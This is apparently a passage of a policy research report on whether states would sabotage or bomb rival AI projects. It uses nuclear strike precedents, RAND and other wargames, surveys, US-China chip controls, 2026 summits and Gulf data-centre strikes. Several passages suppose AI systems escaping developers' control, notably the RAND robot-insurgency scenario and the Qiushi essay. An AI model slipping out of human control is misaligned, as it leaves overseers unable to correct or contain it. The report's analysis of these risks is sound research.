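The Syrian reactor is a useful test because two governments considered bombing it. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to destroy it. Bush declined. He later wrote that the air force could easily have done so, but that an attack without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor itself. The United States was much stronger than Israel and much further from Syrian missiles, so fear of military retaliation cannot explain why it declined and Israel did not. A nuclear-armed Syria would have been a greater danger to Israel, which supports the view that stakes decide whether states use force.

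A comparison from 2003 supports the opposite view. The Bush administration saw both Iraq and North Korea as serious threats. North Korea had expelled inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and may already have had one or two bombs. Iraq had admitted inspectors, who were finding nothing. The United States invaded Iraq and negotiated with North Korea. Bush had other reasons for wanting to overthrow Saddam Hussein, but North Korea's ability to devastate Seoul surely mattered.

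Israel's policy towards Iran is harder to explain by stakes alone. Israel had long described the stakes as extreme, and Netanyahu said in 2012 that nobody could afford "to wait much longer", yet Israel waited 13 years before it openly bombed the nuclear sites. By 2025 Iran had far more enriched uranium, but attacking it had also become less dangerous. In 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets were Iran's main means of retaliation, and had destroyed some of Iran's best air defences.

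These comparisons suggest that fear explains which programmes governments consider attacking, but the prospect of retaliation better explains which ones they attack. This would also explain why Fuhrmann and Kreps found that retaliation doesn't deter, since they counted plans and attacks together. But there are only a few cases, and leaders can misjudge the danger. Iran's limited response to the American strikes in 2025 may have made a larger war look safe in 2026, but this time Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz.

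A target's nuclear weapons seem to make a particularly large difference to whether a state attacks. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after China had the bomb, but held back. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona during the 1991 war and missed. No state has yet carried out a peacetime bombing campaign to stop the weapons programme of a nuclear-armed rival. Fuhrmann and Kreps's three factors are a history of violent conflict, clashing foreign policies and an autocratic target. All three apply to the United States and China, so a Chinese AI project would be a likely target for the United States. But China's nuclear weapons put it outside Fuhrmann and Kreps's sample and make it much more like the cases in which governments held back.

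### Visibility, dispersal and speed in AI

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a country has enriched it. Before the 2025 war they could report Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, yet governments still disagreed about whether Iran wanted a bomb. There is no comparable measure of how close an AI project is to superintelligence. A large data centre is easier to find than a tunnel, but its purpose is hard to judge from outside. Leaders deciding whether to attack an AI project might therefore know exactly where to strike, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but understand the threat as poorly as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

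Iraq and Syria each depended on one reactor, so Israel needed to destroy only one building in each country. Iran's programme was harder to stop because it had several important sites, and its scientists kept their knowledge after buildings were destroyed. An AI project that can move its work between data centres looks more like Iran's programme than Iraq's.

The nearest equivalents of Osirak in AI are the few suppliers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies can often cut off these supplies without force, which makes economic pressure more attractive than it was in most nuclear cases. China cannot do the same to American projects. If it wanted to attack a single point of failure, it would have to consider Taiwan, which would also cut off part of its own chip supply.

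The largest difference between the nuclear cases and AI is speed. Twenty-three years passed between the exposure of Iran's enrichment plant and the first open strikes on it, which gave governments time to try sanctions, sabotage, a deal, and sanctions again. If an AI project were six months from completion, they might have time for something like the 1994 North Korean crisis, but not for a long trial of sanctions. That crisis went from the unloading of the reactor to a signed agreement in five months.

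A short delay could also matter more in AI than it did in Iran. A setback of one or two years made little difference to a programme that lasted decades, but it might let a competitor overtake an AI project. That makes sabotage more tempting for a government that fears being dominated by a rival. The same delay would help a government that fears losing control of AI much less, unless it used the time to make the technology safer or to reach an agreement that stopped others from building it.

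## Games and survey experiments on how people respond to high stakes

No government is known to have faced the decision whether to attack a rival's AI project, but researchers can ask people to make it in games and survey experiments. In a game, officials or analysts play the leaders of a country in an invented crisis. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare the answers, so any clear difference probably comes from what the researchers changed.

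### RAND's "Day After" exercises

Rich Girven of RAND reported in autumn 2025 that RAND had run 52 sessions of nine "Day After" scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. A session lasts two hours, and 10 to 16 people usually play the president's senior national security advisers. Girven says the games are meant to prepare for crises rather than predict them.

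The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to the question of enforcement. In the six runs that Predd and colleagues describe, players learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support.

Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. This matches Burdette and Demelash's view, which Clark quotes, that belief in a lasting first-mover advantage raises the risk of preventive attack. Players more worried about falling behind China wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work, while those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

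This is some evidence that belief in high stakes makes people more willing to take risks with a rival. But an aggressive response can fall far short of an air strike, and players often called for more investment and looser energy rules, which would not interfere with China's project. Players who already distrusted China may also have been quicker both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend harsh measures, without the belief causing the recommendation.

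In another scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and robots and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war and called for an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition against them that included China. If an AI system had escaped human control, players wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

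The number of deaths was the same in every case, so how the players wanted to respond depended less on the size of the harm than on whether they saw an enemy to fight. They also recognised that they could not easily mobilise against China while asking for its help. A government that wrongly blamed China could end up fighting the country whose help it most needed.

Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming pushed players towards aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. However, the attack in the game had already killed people, and players might be much less willing to act against a data centre that had not yet caused any harm.

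Other "Day After" exercises are less informative about rival states. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions with 119 participants, whose proposals included better biological surveillance. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, senior German, Dutch and French officials dealt with a scenario in which criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. A competitor then released an equally capable model for anyone to download, and the officials lost their leverage over the first developer. Neither sanctioning nor bombing a company would retrieve a model released this way.

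### Games with rival teams

In the "Day After" exercises, all participants advise the same president, and the scenario determines China's actions. Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures, typically has four teams, some of which play governments such as the United States and China. Facilitators ran 43 games over four years.

In the games described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said this concern had been rising over time. Because the players chose to attack, this is the most direct support from any of these games for the claim that high stakes lead to force. It also fits mutual assured AI malfunction, which relies on threats from states that are behind, better than it fits Burdette and Demelash's expectation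 that a state is more likely to attack to protect a monopoly. But "sometimes" could mean a few games or many. Players in the same series also reached international agreements, although they had trouble making them robust.

The frequent sabotage between American and Chinese teams in the exercises that Abecassis saw points the same way.

Economic pressure in a game can also raise the risk of war. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players' choice supports the view that governments will use economic tools early. But the higher risk of invasion was the moderator's judgement, and another moderator might have ruled that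 China would smuggle chips and build its own, as it did after the real controls of 2022.

Players can misread each other even when they want to avoid a fight. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. An escalation ladder depends on the target recognising a mild step as mild. If Chinese officials took a small act of sabotage for the start of a larger attack, the United States might lose the chance to stop at the lower steps.

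### Surveys about striking nuclear programmes

Most research on public support for preventive strikes concerns nuclear weapons. Even in simple polls, the answers depend heavily on the question. In September 2017, shortly after North Korea's largest nuclear test, Gallup found that 58 percent of Americans favoured military action if economic and diplomatic efforts failed. Alida Haworth, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino object in *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (2019) that the poll did not make clear whether military action meant a limited strike or all-out war, or whether the United States would use nuclear weapons.

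In a survey published the same month, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans about specific measures. About three-quarters supported tighter sanctions, 40 percent supported air strikes on North Korea's nuclear sites, and 28 percent supported sending troops. The two polls are compatible, since many people seem to prefer sanctions but accept force once told that sanctions have failed. The escalation claim assumes roughly the same order of events.

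Survey wording can also imply that force works. Pew asked Americans whether it was more important to prevent an Iranian bomb, even if that meant military action, or to avoid a war, even if Iran got the bomb. They chose prevention by 58 percent to 30. The American Conservative's *U.S. Public Support for Attacking Iran Much Weaker Than It Appears* criticised the wording for suggesting that military action could prevent a bomb. In the earlier formula *sV − C*, this wording in effect sets the chance of success, *s*, at 100 percent.

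In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they would prefer to destroy a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria with conventional or nuclear weapons, and varied the conventional strike's chance of success. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90 percent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent. The threat was the same in both cases, so more people chose the harsher weapon because the milder one looked less likely to work. A government that lost faith in export controls might likewise turn to harsher measures, even if it feared its rival's AI no more than before.

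Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), instead varied whether the target country was a democracy. They described a state developing nuclear weapons, and in their British survey support for a strike was about 13 percentage points lower when that state was a democracy. The effect was similar in the United States. Respondents saw democracies as less threatening and attacking them as more immoral, while their expectations about the strike's downsides and chances of success hardly mattered. By the same reasoning, Americans would probably be more willing to support an attack on a Chinese AI project than on an equally advanced British one.

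Some people support force almost regardless of what it does to the other side. In a YouGov survey of 3,000 Americans, Haworth, Sagan and Valentino described a North Korean long-range missile test and asked how the United States should respond. Most respondents opposed an attack, but among many who supported one, support did not fall significantly when the story said that American nuclear weapons would kill a million North Korean civilians. Hot Air's *One-third of Americans would support a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea* (2019) calls such a strike pre-emptive, although a missile test does not mean that an attack is imminent.

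The clearest evidence about stakes comes from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a set of survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. The experiments varied how many American troops would die without a nuclear strike. Support for the strike rose steadily with the projected losses, even among people who opposed nuclear weapons. Respondents' preference for a ground war stayed fairly strong up to 1,000 American deaths and weakened beyond that. People appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians could come to support it if the alternative was an attack that would kill millions.

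The study attributes part of this to psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows, and part to one option making another look better. Both effects could occur in an AI crisis. If an adviser says that a superintelligence might kill everyone, bombing a data centre may look like a small harm, even though the bombing is certain to kill people and the disaster is only possible.

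But respondents who must choose between a ground war and a nuclear strike have no peaceful option to abandon. Their answers show that higher stakes can make people accept a worse weapon, but not that higher stakes make people give up on sanctions. Soldiers' deaths are also easier to imagine than the harm a rival's AI project might do, which nobody has seen.

Public opinion could still influence a real decision. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2021 that public opposition made military officers warier of recommending force. That restraint would matter most for air strikes, which governments can rarely hide. But leaders could order covert sabotage without seeking public support.

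### Language models as leaders

Some researchers have language models play the leaders, because they can then repeat a simulation many times at little cost. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), League and Dawson simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. They expected escalation, based on earlier simulations by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues and by Kenneth Payne. The models avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations.

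League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The states again found a way out of the crisis, this time without any demonstrations. The players in these games had set their own goals, so League and Dawson next told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. A model might choose force because of that instruction, and someone who saw only the result could mistake it for evidence about how states behave in crises.

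Models also differ from each other. In a simulation from early 2026, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash had very different strategic styles when they played both sides of a nuclear crisis. If switching to another company's model can change the outcome, the outcome is weak evidence of what a president would do, though it might be good evidence of the advice a president would get from the model used.

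Panda and Reddie wrote in War on the Rocks in April 2026 that human players bring professional knowledge, habits and a tolerance for risk shaped by their careers, some of which may never come out in an interview. In the discussion after a game, players can explain their choices. Panda and Reddie think the value of a game lies in how and why players decide as well as what they decide, particularly when researchers run it only once or twice.

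### Why the answers may not carry over to a real crisis

Players who recommend bombing a data centre in a game face no real retaliation, which could make them bolder than real leaders. They could also be calmer, because they do not have to fear for their families' lives. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so games may overstate or understate the danger of war.

Designers also influence the result through the options they provide. In the "Day After" exercises, players discuss courses of action their staffs present. Someone will probably argue for a strike if it is on the list, but few players may think to add it in two hours if it is missing. The exercise CNAS recommended, on when and how to block a Chinese AGI project, would almost certainly produce more talk of force than one about helping an American company.

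Counting players understates the problem of small samples. People in one room persuade each other, so six sessions with a dozen players each are closer to six observations than to 72. If none of six groups recommended a strike, the true chance that such a group would recommend one could still be nearly 40 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If none of four groups did, it could be over 50 percent.

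Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, argues that games built to simulate combat can reveal military problems but are a poor guide to deterrence, alliances and the control of escalation, because political questions require different information. A game might reliably show that missiles would destroy a data centre but still be useless for estimating whether China would fire back.

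Surveys avoid some of these problems because thousands of people can answer separately. But the questions usually specify how large the threat is. In Two Moonshots, players had to judge for themselves whether China's timetable and the American company's claim were believable, as real leaders would have to. A survey question that states as fact that a rival is six months from superintelligence removes doubt about the threat, which is one of the main reasons for holding back.

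### How to test the claim

The surveys described above do not concern AI, and the AI games did not assign beliefs about the stakes at random. A better test would do both. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* offers a model, because the think tank ran crisis games in 2023 as a randomised trial with experienced players and varied what they knew about a rival's AI. Researchers could use the same method to vary four features of a story about a foreign AI project:

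| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result | The rival gains a modest economic lead | The rival can dominate every other state |
| Time left | Five years | Six months |
| Target | No nuclear weapons | Nuclear forces that would survive an attack |
| Evidence | Inspectors have confirmed the project | Intelligence agencies disagree about it |

All participants would choose from the same list: do nothing, negotiate, impose sanctions, restrict chip sales, sabotage the project covertly, or bomb it. They would also estimate each option's chance of success and risk of war. If high stakes alone drive escalation, people who read about domination should choose sabotage or bombing more often even when they have five years. If speed matters more, shortening the time to six months should have a larger effect than raising the stakes. If the target has nuclear weapons, support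 for bombing should fall and support for sabotage might rise.

Another group could read that the rival is about to lose control of its AI system. Comparing their answers with those of people who read about domination by the rival would separate fear of the AI from fear of the rival. Players in Two Moonshots expressed both fears, in different proportions.

Running the experiment with members of the public would be fairly cheap. If 30 percent of people choose sabotage or force when the stakes are modest and 40 percent when they are high, researchers would need about 700 respondents for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 2,800 for the same chance of detecting a ten-point change in the effect of the stakes when the target has nuclear weapons. Officials are much harder to recruit, and with a sample of 100, researchers could reliably detect only a very large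 effect.

Games would take more work than survey experiments. If a fifth of groups chose force at modest stakes and half did at high stakes, researchers would need nearly 40 groups for each version to detect the difference, or about 1,000 people at 13 players a session. RAND has already run hundreds of simulations, so the scale is not unreasonable. Smaller games would need fewer people. Breakwater, RAND's April 2026 simulation of the US-China AI rivalry, has only two players, so 80 games would need 160 people.

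The researchers should also ask more than once, so they can distinguish participants who would use force from the start from those who turn to it because sanctions disappointed them. After the first choice, they could tell everyone that six weeks of sanctions have had no visible effect and that the project is still running, then offer the same list again. Some participants would move to sabotage or bombing, some would tighten the sanctions, and some might decide to accept the rival's AI.

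## What governments have done so far about rival AI programmes

President Trump declared in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, but his administration had by then been licensing sales of powerful AI chips to China for months. A government's actions are usually a better guide than its speeches to what it would do in a crisis. But no government is publicly known to have faced a rival that seemed months away from superintelligence, so governments' actions so far show how they behave under much less pressure.

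### American decisions on chip sales

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened its controls on AI chips since it took office in January 2025:

| Date | Decision | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | The chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers |
| May 2025 | Dropped a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries | The rule was too bureaucratic and would hurt American innovation |
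| July 2025 | Let H20 sales resume | Chinese developers would keep using American technology |
| December 2025 | Announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 | The sales would support American jobs and bring in revenue |
| January 2026 | Began to review H200 export applications one by one | Conditions on each sale would protect national security |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries | Companies were using foreign data centres to get around the controls |

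Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of the July 2025 decision that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the sales to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

The H200 decision went much further, because that chip is more than six times as fast as the H20. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, and collected a 25 percent tariff by routing the chips from Taiwan through the United States. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the arrangement infuriated China hawks, who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power.

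On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason. The US government had not banned the sales. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China could still buy the H200 with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

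The new rule on foreign data centres came out the day before Kress's announcement. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over chip sales. Huang had resigned the previous week, after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusation a smear. The timing suggests that domestic politics mattered at least as much as any new alarm about Chinese AI.

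### China's countermeasures

China has used its rare earths to pressure Washington, but it has also restricted what its own companies may buy. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip. That September, regulators told the largest Chinese technology companies to stop ordering another chip that Nvidia had made for China. They also made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law.

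Beijing then limited imports of the H200. AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies each got about 10,000. Beijing left another 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong, which would have increased China's computing power by about a fifth, based on ChinaTalk's median estimate. Beijing seems to be preparing for a long contest, in which a domestic chip industry matters more than the next model. If Chinese leaders had expected the AI race to be decided within a year or two, they would probably have let the chips in. They may have worried that Washington could disable the chips remotely, but companies could still have used them for ordinary work and saved Chinese chips for sensitive projects.

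None of these measures interfered directly with an American AI project.

### Whether a government that feared decisive stakes would sell the chips

If American leaders thought that losing the AI race would mean a loss of $30 trillion, roughly a year of the country's output, and that one quarter's chip sales to China raised the chance of losing by one in a thousand, the expected loss from those sales would be $30 billion. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China. A 25 percent tariff on them would bring in about $600 million, so on these assumptions the expected loss would far exceed both the sales and the tariff revenue.

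The administration may have had other interests. It wanted magnets for American factories, a trade truce, purchases from American farmers and a good relationship with Xi. A government can believe that AI will matter enormously in ten years and still worry more about car plants closing next month. Nvidia, which had a great deal to gain from the sales, also lobbied hard for them.

Officials may also have doubted that the stakes were high, or that these chips would affect the outcome. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, and described the H200 as Nvidia's second-tier product. Someone who thinks China is that far behind might see little danger in selling it older hardware, even if they also think AI is extremely important.

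A third explanation is that the sales were meant to keep China dependent on American chips. Nvidia's sales would take revenue from Huawei, and Washington could cut China off later. Washington could therefore have allowed the sales even if it believed the stakes were very high. This explanation matches what Lutnick said about the H20. It explains the H200 less well, because Washington could have offered a considerably slower chip that still beat Huawei's best. The strategy also needed Beijing to let the chips in, which it mostly refused to do.

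Different explanations may be true of different officials, so the policy may not rest on a single belief. Bessent, for example, had publicly differed with Lutnick over chip restrictions before playing down the disagreement in November.

The United States has not yet used all the economic pressure available to it. It still offers licences to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so it is unlikely to have concluded that such pressure is too weak or too slow. If it became alarmed, it could cancel the licences and press its allies for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment before turning to sabotage.

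### Three summits and an AI channel

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their Beijing summit in May produced few major deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). Both governments kept pressuring each other around the time of the visit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike US forces, and that the White House issued a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. When the United States sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, China ordered companies not to comply.

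China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this agreement seventh of eight. The White House said the countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list calls it AI.

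Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel could be very useful if a system escaped its developers' control and the government responsible wanted to warn others. It could also help after a suspicious failure at a data centre, though a saboteur would presumably deny involvement. It does little about the commitment problem, because a phone call cannot show how close a rival is to superintelligence or stop that rival from using its future strength.

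In a speech before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and he rejected global AI regulation at the time of the November summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

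At that summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. This goes further than a 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on AI safety, but Bessent's account the next day was mostly about the military understanding. Such an understanding would not limit how powerful an AI system either country may build, and it would permit an air strike on a data centre if a person ordered it.

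These talks are still a reason to doubt that either government is close to attacking the other's AI projects. Leaders who expected to attack soon would have less use for a channel meant to prevent misunderstandings, although they might keep talking to hide their plans. But the relationship is fragile. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

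### Signs of growing alarm

American officials now often talk about superintelligence, which is only weak evidence that they fear it more, because Trump prefers that word for AI in general. An official who warns about superintelligence may be thinking of today's chatbots.

Their complaints about China are more specific. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Earlier in 2026 the administration responded to a hacking incident linked to China by pressing Anthropic to disable access to two of its most advanced models worldwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Washington evidently thought the models dangerous enough to justify interrupting an American company's business, and its known response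 was to cut off access to the technology, as it does with chips.

In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay saying that the most advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

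Xi's call at the November summit for cooperation on AI safety is consistent with the essay, but a country that is behind also benefits from rules that slow one that is ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators suspected Washington of a similar motive, wanting AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Qiushi is written mainly for party officials, so what it publishes is a somewhat better guide to the party's thinking than a summit speech. But the essay does not set policy, and it does not show how China would treat a foreign project that it considered dangerous.

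The essay warns about losing control of AI, whereas American officials talk mostly about China getting ahead. If Chinese leaders also worry about losing control of AI, they could come to see an American project as a threat even if they were sure Washington had no hostile intentions.

### The data-centre strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike near a third data centre, in Bahrain, damaged it too. The damage interrupted banking and payment services.

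Iran does not seem to have been trying to stop AI development. The Iranian news agency Fars said the attack in Bahrain was meant to identify how data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran was also attacking many other targets across the Gulf at the time. As Landymore reported, the sites were not AI data centres, and American companies train most of their leading models in the United States, far beyond the range of Iranian drones. Hitting the sites would therefore have done almost nothing to slow American AI.

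The strikes show that a state at war may treat a private company's data centres as targets, even in countries that are not its main enemy. Ukraine's attack on Yandex in October was a second example. Each attack makes the next one less shocking, which could make states slightly more willing to strike an AI project.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials discovered the error only shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News'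 *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

The incident is relevant to AI enforcement because the United States came close to using force against a nuclear power's shipping on bad evidence, though the alleged cargo had nothing to do with AI development. Boarding one ship is much less dangerous than bombing a site in China, and American forces were already fighting a war in the region. Even so, China's nuclear weapons did not prevent officers from planning a small operation. This supports Mueller's view that nuclear deterrence works best against major attacks.

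A boarding party can check a report on a ship by opening its containers, but there is no check that simple for a data centre. Analysts would probably also use AI to sort through the evidence about an AI project, as they did with the ship.

False alarms are a particular danger when real threats are rare. Suppose one in 100 suspicious AI projects is really close to superintelligence. Even if analysts always recognise the dangerous one and wrongly flag only 5 percent of the others, they will raise about five false alarms for each real one. Further checks can reduce that number, and a check seems to have caught the mistake about the ship. But leaders who believed they had only days might skip these checks because they take time.

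### What silence about sabotage can show

The lack of any publicly known attack on a rival's AI project is much weaker evidence against covert sabotage than against air strikes. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that some state has attacked a rival's project at 30 percent. If such an attack would have a 99 percent chance of becoming public, as a bombing raid might, the lack of reports should lower the estimate to less than half a percent. If it would have only a 20 percent chance, as a careful cyber operation might, the estimate should fall only to about 26 percent.

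Stuxnet shows how long a successful operation can stay hidden. An early version was in use by 2007, but security researchers did not discover the worm until 2010 and did not identify the early version until 2013. A company that discovered sabotage of its AI project might also keep quiet to protect its reputation, and its government might prefer secrecy to avoid having to retaliate.

Preparations for sabotage have occasionally become public. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and communications companies, in some cases keeping their access for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. They did not say that AI companies were the target, but losing electricity or communications could also disrupt data centres. China denied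 responsibility.
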